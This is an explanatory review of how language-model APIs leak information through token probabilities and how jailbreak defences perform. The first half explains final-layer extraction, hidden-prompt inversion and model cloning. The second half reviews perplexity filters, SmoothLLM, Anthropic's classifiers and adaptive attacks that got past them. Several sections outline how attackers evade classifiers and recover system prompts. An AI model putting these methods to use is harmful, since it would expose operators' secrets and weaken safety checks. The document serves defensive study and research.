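Some services let customers read a model's token probabilities as well as influence them, which helps customers judge the model's confidence in an answer. An outsider who collects enough of these probabilities can work out the size of the model's internal representation, copy its final layer, or reconstruct a prompt the operator meant to keep hidden. In 2024 researchers recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google have since restricted their APIs, and several newer models return token probabilities only in some settings or not at all. These restrictions hinder attacks that need exact numbers, but an attacker can still learn from the text of the answers.

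### Why customers want the numbers

Suppose a museum uses a model to label each visitor's letter "owls" or "other". A label with a logprob of −0.05 has a probability of 95%, so the museum can accept it. A logprob of −0.6 means 55%, so a staff member should check the letter.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, can return logprobs, the log probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. The uses Google lists include classification, autocomplete and evaluating answers based on retrieved documents. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one customer said they had used logprobs as a confidence score for such answers but had to stop after switching to GPT-5 mini.

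A token's probability is not the probability that the answer is true. A model can give a wrong answer a high probability, and one that recognises a barn owl may split its probability between the English and Latin names. Logprobs can still help identify the answers that most need checking. Safety researchers also need the raw scores, for example to calculate Li and Liu's measure of how strongly a model favours refusal.

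### Thousands of scores from far fewer numbers

Just before it picks a token, a language model has condensed the text so far into a hidden vector *h*, a list of *d* numbers. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary and *d* columns. The result is the list of logits:

$$z = Wh$$

*V* is usually much larger than *d*. The original LLaMA models, for instance, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. The logits therefore can't vary independently of one another.

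A toy model with five tokens (*V* = 5) and two hidden numbers (*d* = 2) shows the effect. Let its matrix be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with rows for "trees", "barns", "holes", "cliffs" and "boots". Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | trees | barns | holes | cliffs | boots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Young owls sleep in" | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
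| "Old owls sleep in" | (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| "Tired owls sleep in" | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the two columns of *W*, so all possible lists lie on a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of a five-dimensional space. An outsider can discover this from the logits alone. The first two lists point in different directions, since neither is a multiple of the other. The third is exactly twice the first minus the second, so it adds no new direction, and neither will any later list. The number of independent lists, called the rank, stops growing at 2, the value of *d*.

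The same reasoning works at any size. If a matrix *Q* holds the logits from many prompts, one prompt per column, then *Q* = *WH*, where *H* holds the hidden vectors. The rank of *Q* can't exceed *d*, and it equals *d* if *W* has rank *d* and the prompts are numerous and varied enough.

Services that offer these scores return logprobs instead of logits, but the pattern remains because logprobs differ from each other by the same amounts as the logits. Subtracting one token's logprob from all the others gives these differences, which depend on only *d* numbers.

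A large enough collection of logits also determines *W*, though not uniquely. For any invertible matrix *G* of size *d* by *d*,

$$(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$$

so a model with the matrix *WG* and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would produce exactly the same logits. An outsider can recover the final layer only up to this unknown *G*.

### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested this idea on six open models whose sizes they could check. Rounding errors blur the pattern in real outputs, so they used singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. The values drop sharply after the *d*-th. The method's estimate was correct or off by one for five of the six models. It gave 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, and further analysis showed that the model effectively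 uses only 757 of its dimensions.

They then tested five commercial models with OpenAI's permission. The costs below are in US dollars.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
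| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 ones. The often-quoted figure of under $2,000 for extracting GPT-3.5's final layer is an estimate for one version, and the estimate for the other is four times as high. According to one sentence in the paper, the layer-stealing attack succeeded on all five models, but the cost table lists it as not attempted on the last three, to keep their weights secure.

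Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew was vulnerable about the attack and deleted the data they had extracted from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond the last layer, and no immediate practical consequence of learning that layer. However, the hidden size gives competitors a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The broader lesson for interface design was that two settings that looked harmless, logprobs and logit bias, could together reveal exact details of a commercial model to customers.

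Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. But they estimated the hidden size at 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have raised the measurement. That is a reasonable guess, but the measurement alone doesn't establish it. The confirmation that Carlini and colleagues received doesn't establish it either, because it covered different versions and the numbers remain unpublished.

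### Using the same pattern to audit a model

Finlayson and colleagues prefer to treat the leak as useful, because the subspace that contains a model's logits works as a signature that two different models are very unlikely to share. If the toy service later returned the logits (6, 3, 3, 0, 1), a customer would know that the final layer had changed, because no mixture of the two columns of *W* could produce them.

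In a test on Pythia-70M, a small open model with many saved versions from its training, an output fitted the subspace of the version that produced it, but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. The researchers suggest that customers could use such comparisons to detect a provider's unannounced updates.

| What a customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
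| Different logits, same subspace | A changed hidden prompt, or an update that left the final layer alone |
| Different subspace, but only in a few directions | A LoRA update, a cheap form of fine-tuning |
| Different subspace | Full fine-tuning |

The second row doesn't distinguish a harmless edit to the system prompt from a substantial change to the model's other layers. The third row is still theoretical because the researchers left an efficient way of detecting LoRA updates to future work.

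An auditor could also use the signature to catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if a hidden prompt disguises the model's identity. A match would be strong evidence, but a mismatch would prove little, since slight fine-tuning can change the signature.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers, who therefore need not change their APIs. Their case is persuasive for the hidden size, because knowing it does not let a competitor rebuild the model. It is weaker for full logits, which also help people recover hidden prompts. They answer that prompt recovery was already a known threat and that their method only makes it more efficient, but a more efficient method matters when cost is the main obstacle. A provider could keep most of the benefit by giving full logits only to approved auditors, although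 customers would then have to trust those auditors instead of checking for themselves.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Operators often treat their system prompts as confidential, and some prompts contain private information. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed that the probabilities for a single next token contain a surprising amount of information about the text before it. In one experiment, they replaced a word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym. Many tokens later, the most likely next words were almost the same, but small differences remained among the very unlikely ones.

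They then trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities Llama 2 7B produced for them. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word, and many of its mistakes were close. For example, given the probabilities for a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, it produced a nearly identical question about *The Catcher in the Rye*.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities for many successive tokens of the answer. Some parts of a prompt may affect only later tokens, so each token can add information. The low-rank pattern made this practical, because about *d* numbers per token hold the same information as the full list of *V*. The table shows how many prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat each method recovered exactly.

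| Method | General instructions | Requests for code | Conversations with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its prompt (best of 20 wordings) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverter trained on the text of answers | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Inverter of Morris and colleagues (one token's probabilities) | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Inverter of Nazir and colleagues (64 tokens' probabilities) | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

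The last row shows that probabilities can reveal far more than text. But a provider that hides them would still be at risk, since the inverter in the second row recovered about a fifth of the general instructions from text alone.

System prompts, the most likely target in practice, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues measured recovery with token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of the prompt's tokens that the inverter found. Their method scored 38.3 out of 100 on one set of system prompts, compared with 25.3 for the text-based inverter. On another set the scores were 34.1 and 32.2, a difference within the margin of error. Training on 50 examples from each set raised the method's scores to 50.7 and 43.7. Recovery at that level may reveal a prompt's subject and some of its rules, but not its exact wording.

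An inverter also works best on the model it was trained for. Nazir and colleagues' inverter scored 37.7 on general instructions when they applied it to Mistral 7B without further training, well below the text-based inverter's 61.0. An attacker who wanted the best results on a commercial model would therefore need that model's probabilities for many known prompts; Nazir and colleagues used about two million. Newer safety training may also help, since they recovered only 32.6% of general instructions from Llama 3 Instruct, but they warn operators not to rely on cost or training to protect sensitive prompts. An operator can avoid the worst outcome by keeping passwords and personal data out of the prompt.

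### Copying a small model from its logits

In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) tried to copy more than a model's final layer. They recovered that layer from the model's logits, kept it fixed, and trained new layers beneath it to imitate the model's outputs on public text. They report that the process took less than 24 hours of GPU time. The internal representations of a clone with as many layers as the original were 97.6% similar to the original's.

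The only model tested was distilGPT-2, which has about 81 million parameters, though the abstract describes the results as a warning about how quickly an attacker can clone a large language model. The final layer of distilGPT-2 has about 39 million parameters (50,257 × 768), so recovering it gives the attacker nearly half of the model's parameters. In LLaMA 65B, the same layer has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. The rest of a large model is also far harder to imitate.

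The quality of the copy is also uncertain. Gharami and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The clone's perplexity was only 7.3% higher than the original's, at 1,959 compared with 1,826. But a perplexity of 1,826 means the original predicted the test text very badly, so the clone's similar score is weak evidence that it is a faithful copy.

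The attack also assumes that the service returns exact logits for more than *d* tokens, or at least 769 for distilGPT-2. Gharami and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that Carlini and colleagues obtained logits from commercial APIs through prompt engineering, but that earlier attack relied on API settings that providers have since restricted. The Gharami study is a good reason not to publish full logits, but it doesn't show that anyone could clone a current commercial model this way.

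### What each restriction costs

Andriushchenko and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can also use logprobs to search for jailbreaks, by checking whether a change to the prompt has made a compliant answer more likely. Providers therefore have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to restrict logprobs.

Withholding logprobs is the simplest restriction, but customers lose their confidence scores and outside researchers lose a way to test models. Carlini and colleagues found that if the service still offers logit bias, an attacker can target the final layer without logprobs at about ten times the cost. Withholding logprobs doesn't fully protect prompts either. Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and set the temperature to zero, which removes the variety customers want in creative writing. Later results for text-based inverters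 suggest that returning text alone is not enough.

Returning only the few highest logprobs inconveniences customers much less. The museum needs the probability of the chosen label and perhaps one alternative, not those of 100,000 other tokens. This restriction could protect against prompt recovery, because Morris and colleagues' inverter worked poorly until it had almost the whole list. But it is not enough by itself, because Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to obtain the remaining values from commercial APIs that returned only a few.

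A service can also round the values or add noise. Rounding 95.1% to 95% would not affect the museum, but Carlini and colleagues warn that enough noise to stop their attack could make the outputs less useful. If the noise changes with every request, an attacker can reduce it by averaging replies, and averaging 100 replies cuts a random error to about a tenth. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API already gave slightly different values for identical requests. They estimated that this raised the number of requests they needed about fivefold, but it did not stop them.

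Carlini and colleagues also propose more targeted noise that makes a model look wider than it is. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. The noise has little effect on the model's predictions and would mislead anyone trying to measure its size, but it would also make an honest audit harder to interpret.

A provider can block requests that combine logprobs and logit bias while still letting customers use each feature separately. OpenAI introduced a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer tested one chat model, since retired, and found a stricter rule: it accepted logit bias but never logprobs. Blocking the combination helps mainly by making attacks more expensive. A tenfold increase would raise the estimated cost of extracting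 GPT-3.5's final layer from $2,000 to $20,000, but the cost for ada only from $4 to $40.

Removing logit bias is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, and Nazir and colleagues agree that its removal would block their attack. But customers would lose a way to ban unwanted words or keep an answer within a set of options. Carlini and colleagues suggest offering a list of banned tokens instead, which would preserve some of these uses. They warn that other settings, such as unrestricted temperature, might leak the same information.

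Rate limits keep every feature available but can make a feature impractical to use. In the thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Google customer reported reaching a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls, which is too few for almost any evaluation. A more generous limit is easier to evade, because an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues note that a provider could respond by pooling records across customers, but at a risk to customers' privacy. Attackers can also share what they learn, so a per-customer limit doesn't force each attacker to start from scratch.

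The only complete fix for the low-rank leak is a model whose logits do not have this structure. Finlayson and colleagues point to several such designs, but a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

None of these measures prevents distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's text answers without seeing any probabilities. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing the final layer adds any serious threat beyond distillation. For most providers, distillation is probably the larger commercial risk, and restricting logprobs only makes it less efficient.

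### Which models return logprobs

Providers mostly withhold logprobs for their newer models, but their rules vary and their documentation is often incomplete. Much of the evidence comes from customers who tested the APIs.

| Provider | Models | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | Yes in customers' tests, but not in every setting |
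| OpenAI | GPT-6 models | Not clear from the API reference |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | No, according to customers |
| Google | Gemini 4 models | Not clear |
| Anthropic | Claude models | No in 2024, and not clear for newer ones |

OpenAI's API reference still describes a setting that returns the logprob of each output token, but does not list which models accept it. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return logprobs only when the customer turns reasoning off. The reason may be practical, since a reasoning model's final answer depends on hidden text, but OpenAI may also have had security in mind.

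Even where OpenAI allows logprobs, they have not always worked. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* received the chosen token's logprob from all four models in the second row of the table. When they asked for two or more alternatives at each position, GPT-5.1 returned them, but the other three gave a server error. GPT-5.4 later returned up to 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The errors look more like faults than a policy, because a model that doesn't support the feature normally returns a message saying so.

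Google promoted logprobs when it launched them on Vertex AI in 2025, then restricted them within about a year. A customer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to reject requests for logprobs. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Google's newer Interactions API has no fields for logprobs, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

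A customer whose product depends on confidence scores should therefore test whether the exact model, API and reasoning setting returns token probabilities before switching. A security team should run the same test and also check whether the API accepts logit bias, because the combination made the 2024 attacks cheap.

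## Defences that cover every kind of input

Some defences do not depend on knowing which trick an attacker will use. The first, from 2023, flagged unlikely text or altered every prompt before the model read it. They stopped attacks that looked like gibberish but missed many written in fluent language, and they interfered with ordinary requests. Newer classifiers that assess a request together with its answer have done much better in tests and take little compute to run. Attackers who know a defence and have enough time still usually get past it, so operators also need to limit what an agent can do if someone misleads it.

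### Filters for unlikely text

The best-known automated attack of 2023, GCG, used a search program to find a string of tokens that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. The strings mostly looked like gibberish, so researchers tried to detect them by their perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, calculated it as

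$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

where *x* is a text of *t* tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The perplexity is about 7. If a typo makes the last token 10,000 times less likely, the perplexity rises to about 71. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the same typo would raise it by only about 26%, so some filters score short stretches of the prompt separately.

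*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports scores from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. The typo doesn't change the meaning, but it raises the score far more than reversing the meaning does.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters on GCG attacks against five small models. At most 1% of the attacks got through. But the filters flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, or 8.9% when they scored every stretch of ten tokens separately.

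Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores among ordinary prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. Some scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas GCG prompts are long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

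A perplexity filter might catch a request in Base64 or one full of lookalike letters. It is unlikely to flag invented conversations, harmless padding or a request scattered through normal sentences, and it can't detect a changed logit.

Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the search program optimized for low perplexity as well as the model's compliance. At most about a third of these attacks got past the filter that scored short stretches of text, and the attacks became weaker. That result depended on the search programs of the time. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), many later methods produce fluent text, and perplexity has become "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy".

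### False alarms in ordinary traffic

A false-alarm rate of a few percent is worse than it sounds because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests will flag 95 attacks and 9,999 honest requests, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. In general, if a share π of requests are attacks, the share of flags that are correct is

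$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR is the share of attacks the filter catches and FPR is the share of honest requests it wrongly flags.

Catching every attack would add only five correct flags. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would cut false flags to about 500, and about one flag in six would then be correct. At the 8.9% false-alarm rate that Jain and colleagues measured, the filter would flag nearly 89,000 honest requests.

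The harm also depends on what the system does with a flagged prompt. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one in ten honest requests, but thought a perplexity filter could still be useful if it sent suspicious prompts for further checks instead of dropping them.

### Altering every prompt

Another early approach was to change the prompt enough to break an attack while keeping the prompt's meaning. Jain and colleagues tested two versions. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each prompt before the target model read it. In the other, called retokenisation, the tokeniser randomly skipped some of its usual merges, so that "studying" might reach the target model as "study" and "ing". The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

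| Model | Plain request | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | GCG, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5–6% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 95–96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | Not tested |
| Falcon 7B | 78% | 70% | Not tested | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed the gibberish but usually kept the harmful request, so the attack's success rate fell to roughly that of the plain request. This works for Vicuna, which refuses most plain requests, but not for Alpaca, which answers nearly all of them. Paraphrasing also reduced the quality of ordinary answers by about 10–15%, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes answered a question instead of rewording it. Paraphrasing a contract or a computer program also risks changing its meaning.

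Retokenisation was weaker, and on Vicuna it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Geh and colleagues later found the same weakness in other models.

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed making several copies of each prompt and randomly changing some characters in each one. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The method helps against GCG strings because they often stop working when a tenth of their characters change.

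If each altered copy has an independent chance α of defeating the attack, and the number of copies *N* is odd, the chance that the majority is harmless is

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^{k}(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

With five copies, the attack fails 94% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 32% of the time if α is 0.4, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting therefore helps against fragile strings but can weaken the defence against a persuasive message that still makes sense with a few typos.

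The experiments broadly fit this. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to less than 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to less than 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, an attack that writes fluent text, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but it did much better on GPT-3.5.

Changing characters also made the models less accurate. Llama 2's score on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed. Robey and colleagues avoided much of this loss with a version that answers the original prompt if the vote finds no attack. But *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes methods that change characters as having an unfavourable trade-off between safety and ordinary performance.

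Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computing, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string and SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to answer a prompt. However, an attacker can reuse a string, while the operator has to generate extra answers for every honest request. A service that receives a million requests a day and makes ten copies of each would have to generate ten million answers a day.

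### Classifiers trained from written rules

Later filters learned to recognise harmful content rather than odd spelling. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

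A language model without refusal training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates these examples, paraphrases them, places them inside known jailbreaks, or combines several of these changes. An automated attacker adds long prompts and conversations with several turns. Anthropic also includes a large set of harmless requests from contractors, so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.

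This training addresses the gap that Wei and colleagues identified because it presents the same forbidden meaning in many forms. Developers can also cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

The first version had separate classifiers for input and output. The output classifier rescored the answer after every token and stopped it once the score passed a threshold. The input classifier also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier might fail to decode an answer written in that code.

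Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No one got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed because of a fault in the surrounding software that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

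The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of live traffic and used 23.7% more compute. The strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak in the first generation.

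### Judging the question and the answer together

Classifiers that check inputs and outputs separately can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. Suppose a user asks a model to write "lighthouse" in place of "owl". An answer about what lighthouses feed their chicks would pass an output filter for owls, although anyone who had read the request would understand it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this weakness in the first generation. Other attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a difficult science test, one method reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another reduced it only to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably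 find methods that weaken the model even less.

The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then judges each new part of the answer in that context. It more than halved the number of serious weaknesses attackers found per attempt, but took 50% more compute to run than the two separate classifiers.

Like Anthropic's classifiers, Huang and colleagues' guardrails had access to the whole conversation, but they still performed badly against an invented alphabet, so context alone isn't enough. Anthropic's advantage may come from training its classifiers on many disguised examples, although no study has compared the two approaches directly.

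### A cheap first check inside the model

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less of it in front of the more demanding one. A flag from the first classifier only triggers a check by the second, so the first can be quite sensitive without blocking many honest users. In one version, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier.

The final system replaces this first classifier with a probe, a small program that reads the main model's internal state while the model works. For each token, the probe calculates

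$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here *hₜ* is the list of the main model's internal values at token *t*, *w* is a list of learned weights, and *b* is a constant. The function *σ* turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The main model has already computed its internal values, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

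A single strange token could trigger a false alarm, so during training the researchers averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 20%. The score of 8 alone would give more than 99.9%. The deployed probe uses a running average for the same purpose.

When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

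| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model.

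The improvement in safety is less certain because the counts are small. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The classifiers also protected different models across the tests, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals is based on comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt first-generation system, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Two of the intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

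No one found a universal jailbreak in the final system during more than 1,700 hours of testing. The two-classifier design had also passed this kind of test, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A clean bounty result is therefore good evidence that a system is hard to break, but experts may still be able to break it.

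Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal state harder to manipulate than its final answer. That is plausible, but the prefills that Yang and colleagues studied weakened such internal signals, so developers should test probes against attacks that target the internal state.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design, but its first stage is a fast filter that looks for topics such as biology rather than for jailbreaks. Such a filter would still need to recognise a topic that a user has disguised.

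### When a second filter helps

The value of a second filter depends on which attacks it misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time. If they fail on the same inputs, the second adds nothing and the system still misses 10%. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

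If filter B misses half of the attacks that get past filter A, the system misses 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely their filters' scores agreed on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute. They chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair.

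Adding filters can also add false alarms. If each of two filters wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests and either can block a request, together they may block up to 2%. Anthropic's design limits this problem because the probe can't block a request without the second classifier's score.

An adaptive attacker can also search for inputs that get past both filters, so a low overlap on old attacks doesn't guarantee a low overlap on new ones.

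### Tests by attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks came from several kinds of search program and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

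| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Above 90% |
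| Separate filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76–95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relied on a hidden check, and the attack got past it every time. Some defences did far worse than in earlier tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in a benchmark, and the reported figure for MetaSecAlign had been 2%.

The results show that a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against new ones. They can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences with different tasks and attacks. On one set of scenarios that both attempted, a search program succeeded in 69% and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests only with automated attacks can therefore miss serious weaknesses.

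Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that many real attackers lack. They did not limit computing power, and their attack program received the filters' decisions and also their confidence scores, which a commercial service can hide. The human participants still succeeded, though they often had only limited information.

Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences in the study, and they have had more human testing than most. The study is still a reason to give that human testing more weight than the 95% figure, which came from an automated test.

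### How much a higher cost is worth

Defenders can reply that a useful filter doesn't have to be unbreakable. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should judge attacks by the computing they require, since an attack that requires too much may never happen. They also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows every detail of a commercial filter, because companies keep these details secret.

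Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors. But they agree that filters are useful in practice because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

The right standard depends on the attacker and the harm. A spammer who needs thousands of successes may give up if each one takes an hour. Someone who wants help with a weapon may accept weeks of work for one method that succeeds repeatedly. In the test of Anthropic's final system, the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which would deter many people but not a determined group.

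Making an attack harder also gives the operator more time to respond. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts leaves many log entries, which helps if someone reviews them and can close accounts or update the filter. But once someone publishes a working method, others can use it with almost no effort, so the operator can lose this advantage by responding slowly.

### Safeguards on models released in 2026

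It can be hard to agree on whether a safeguard has failed. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak.

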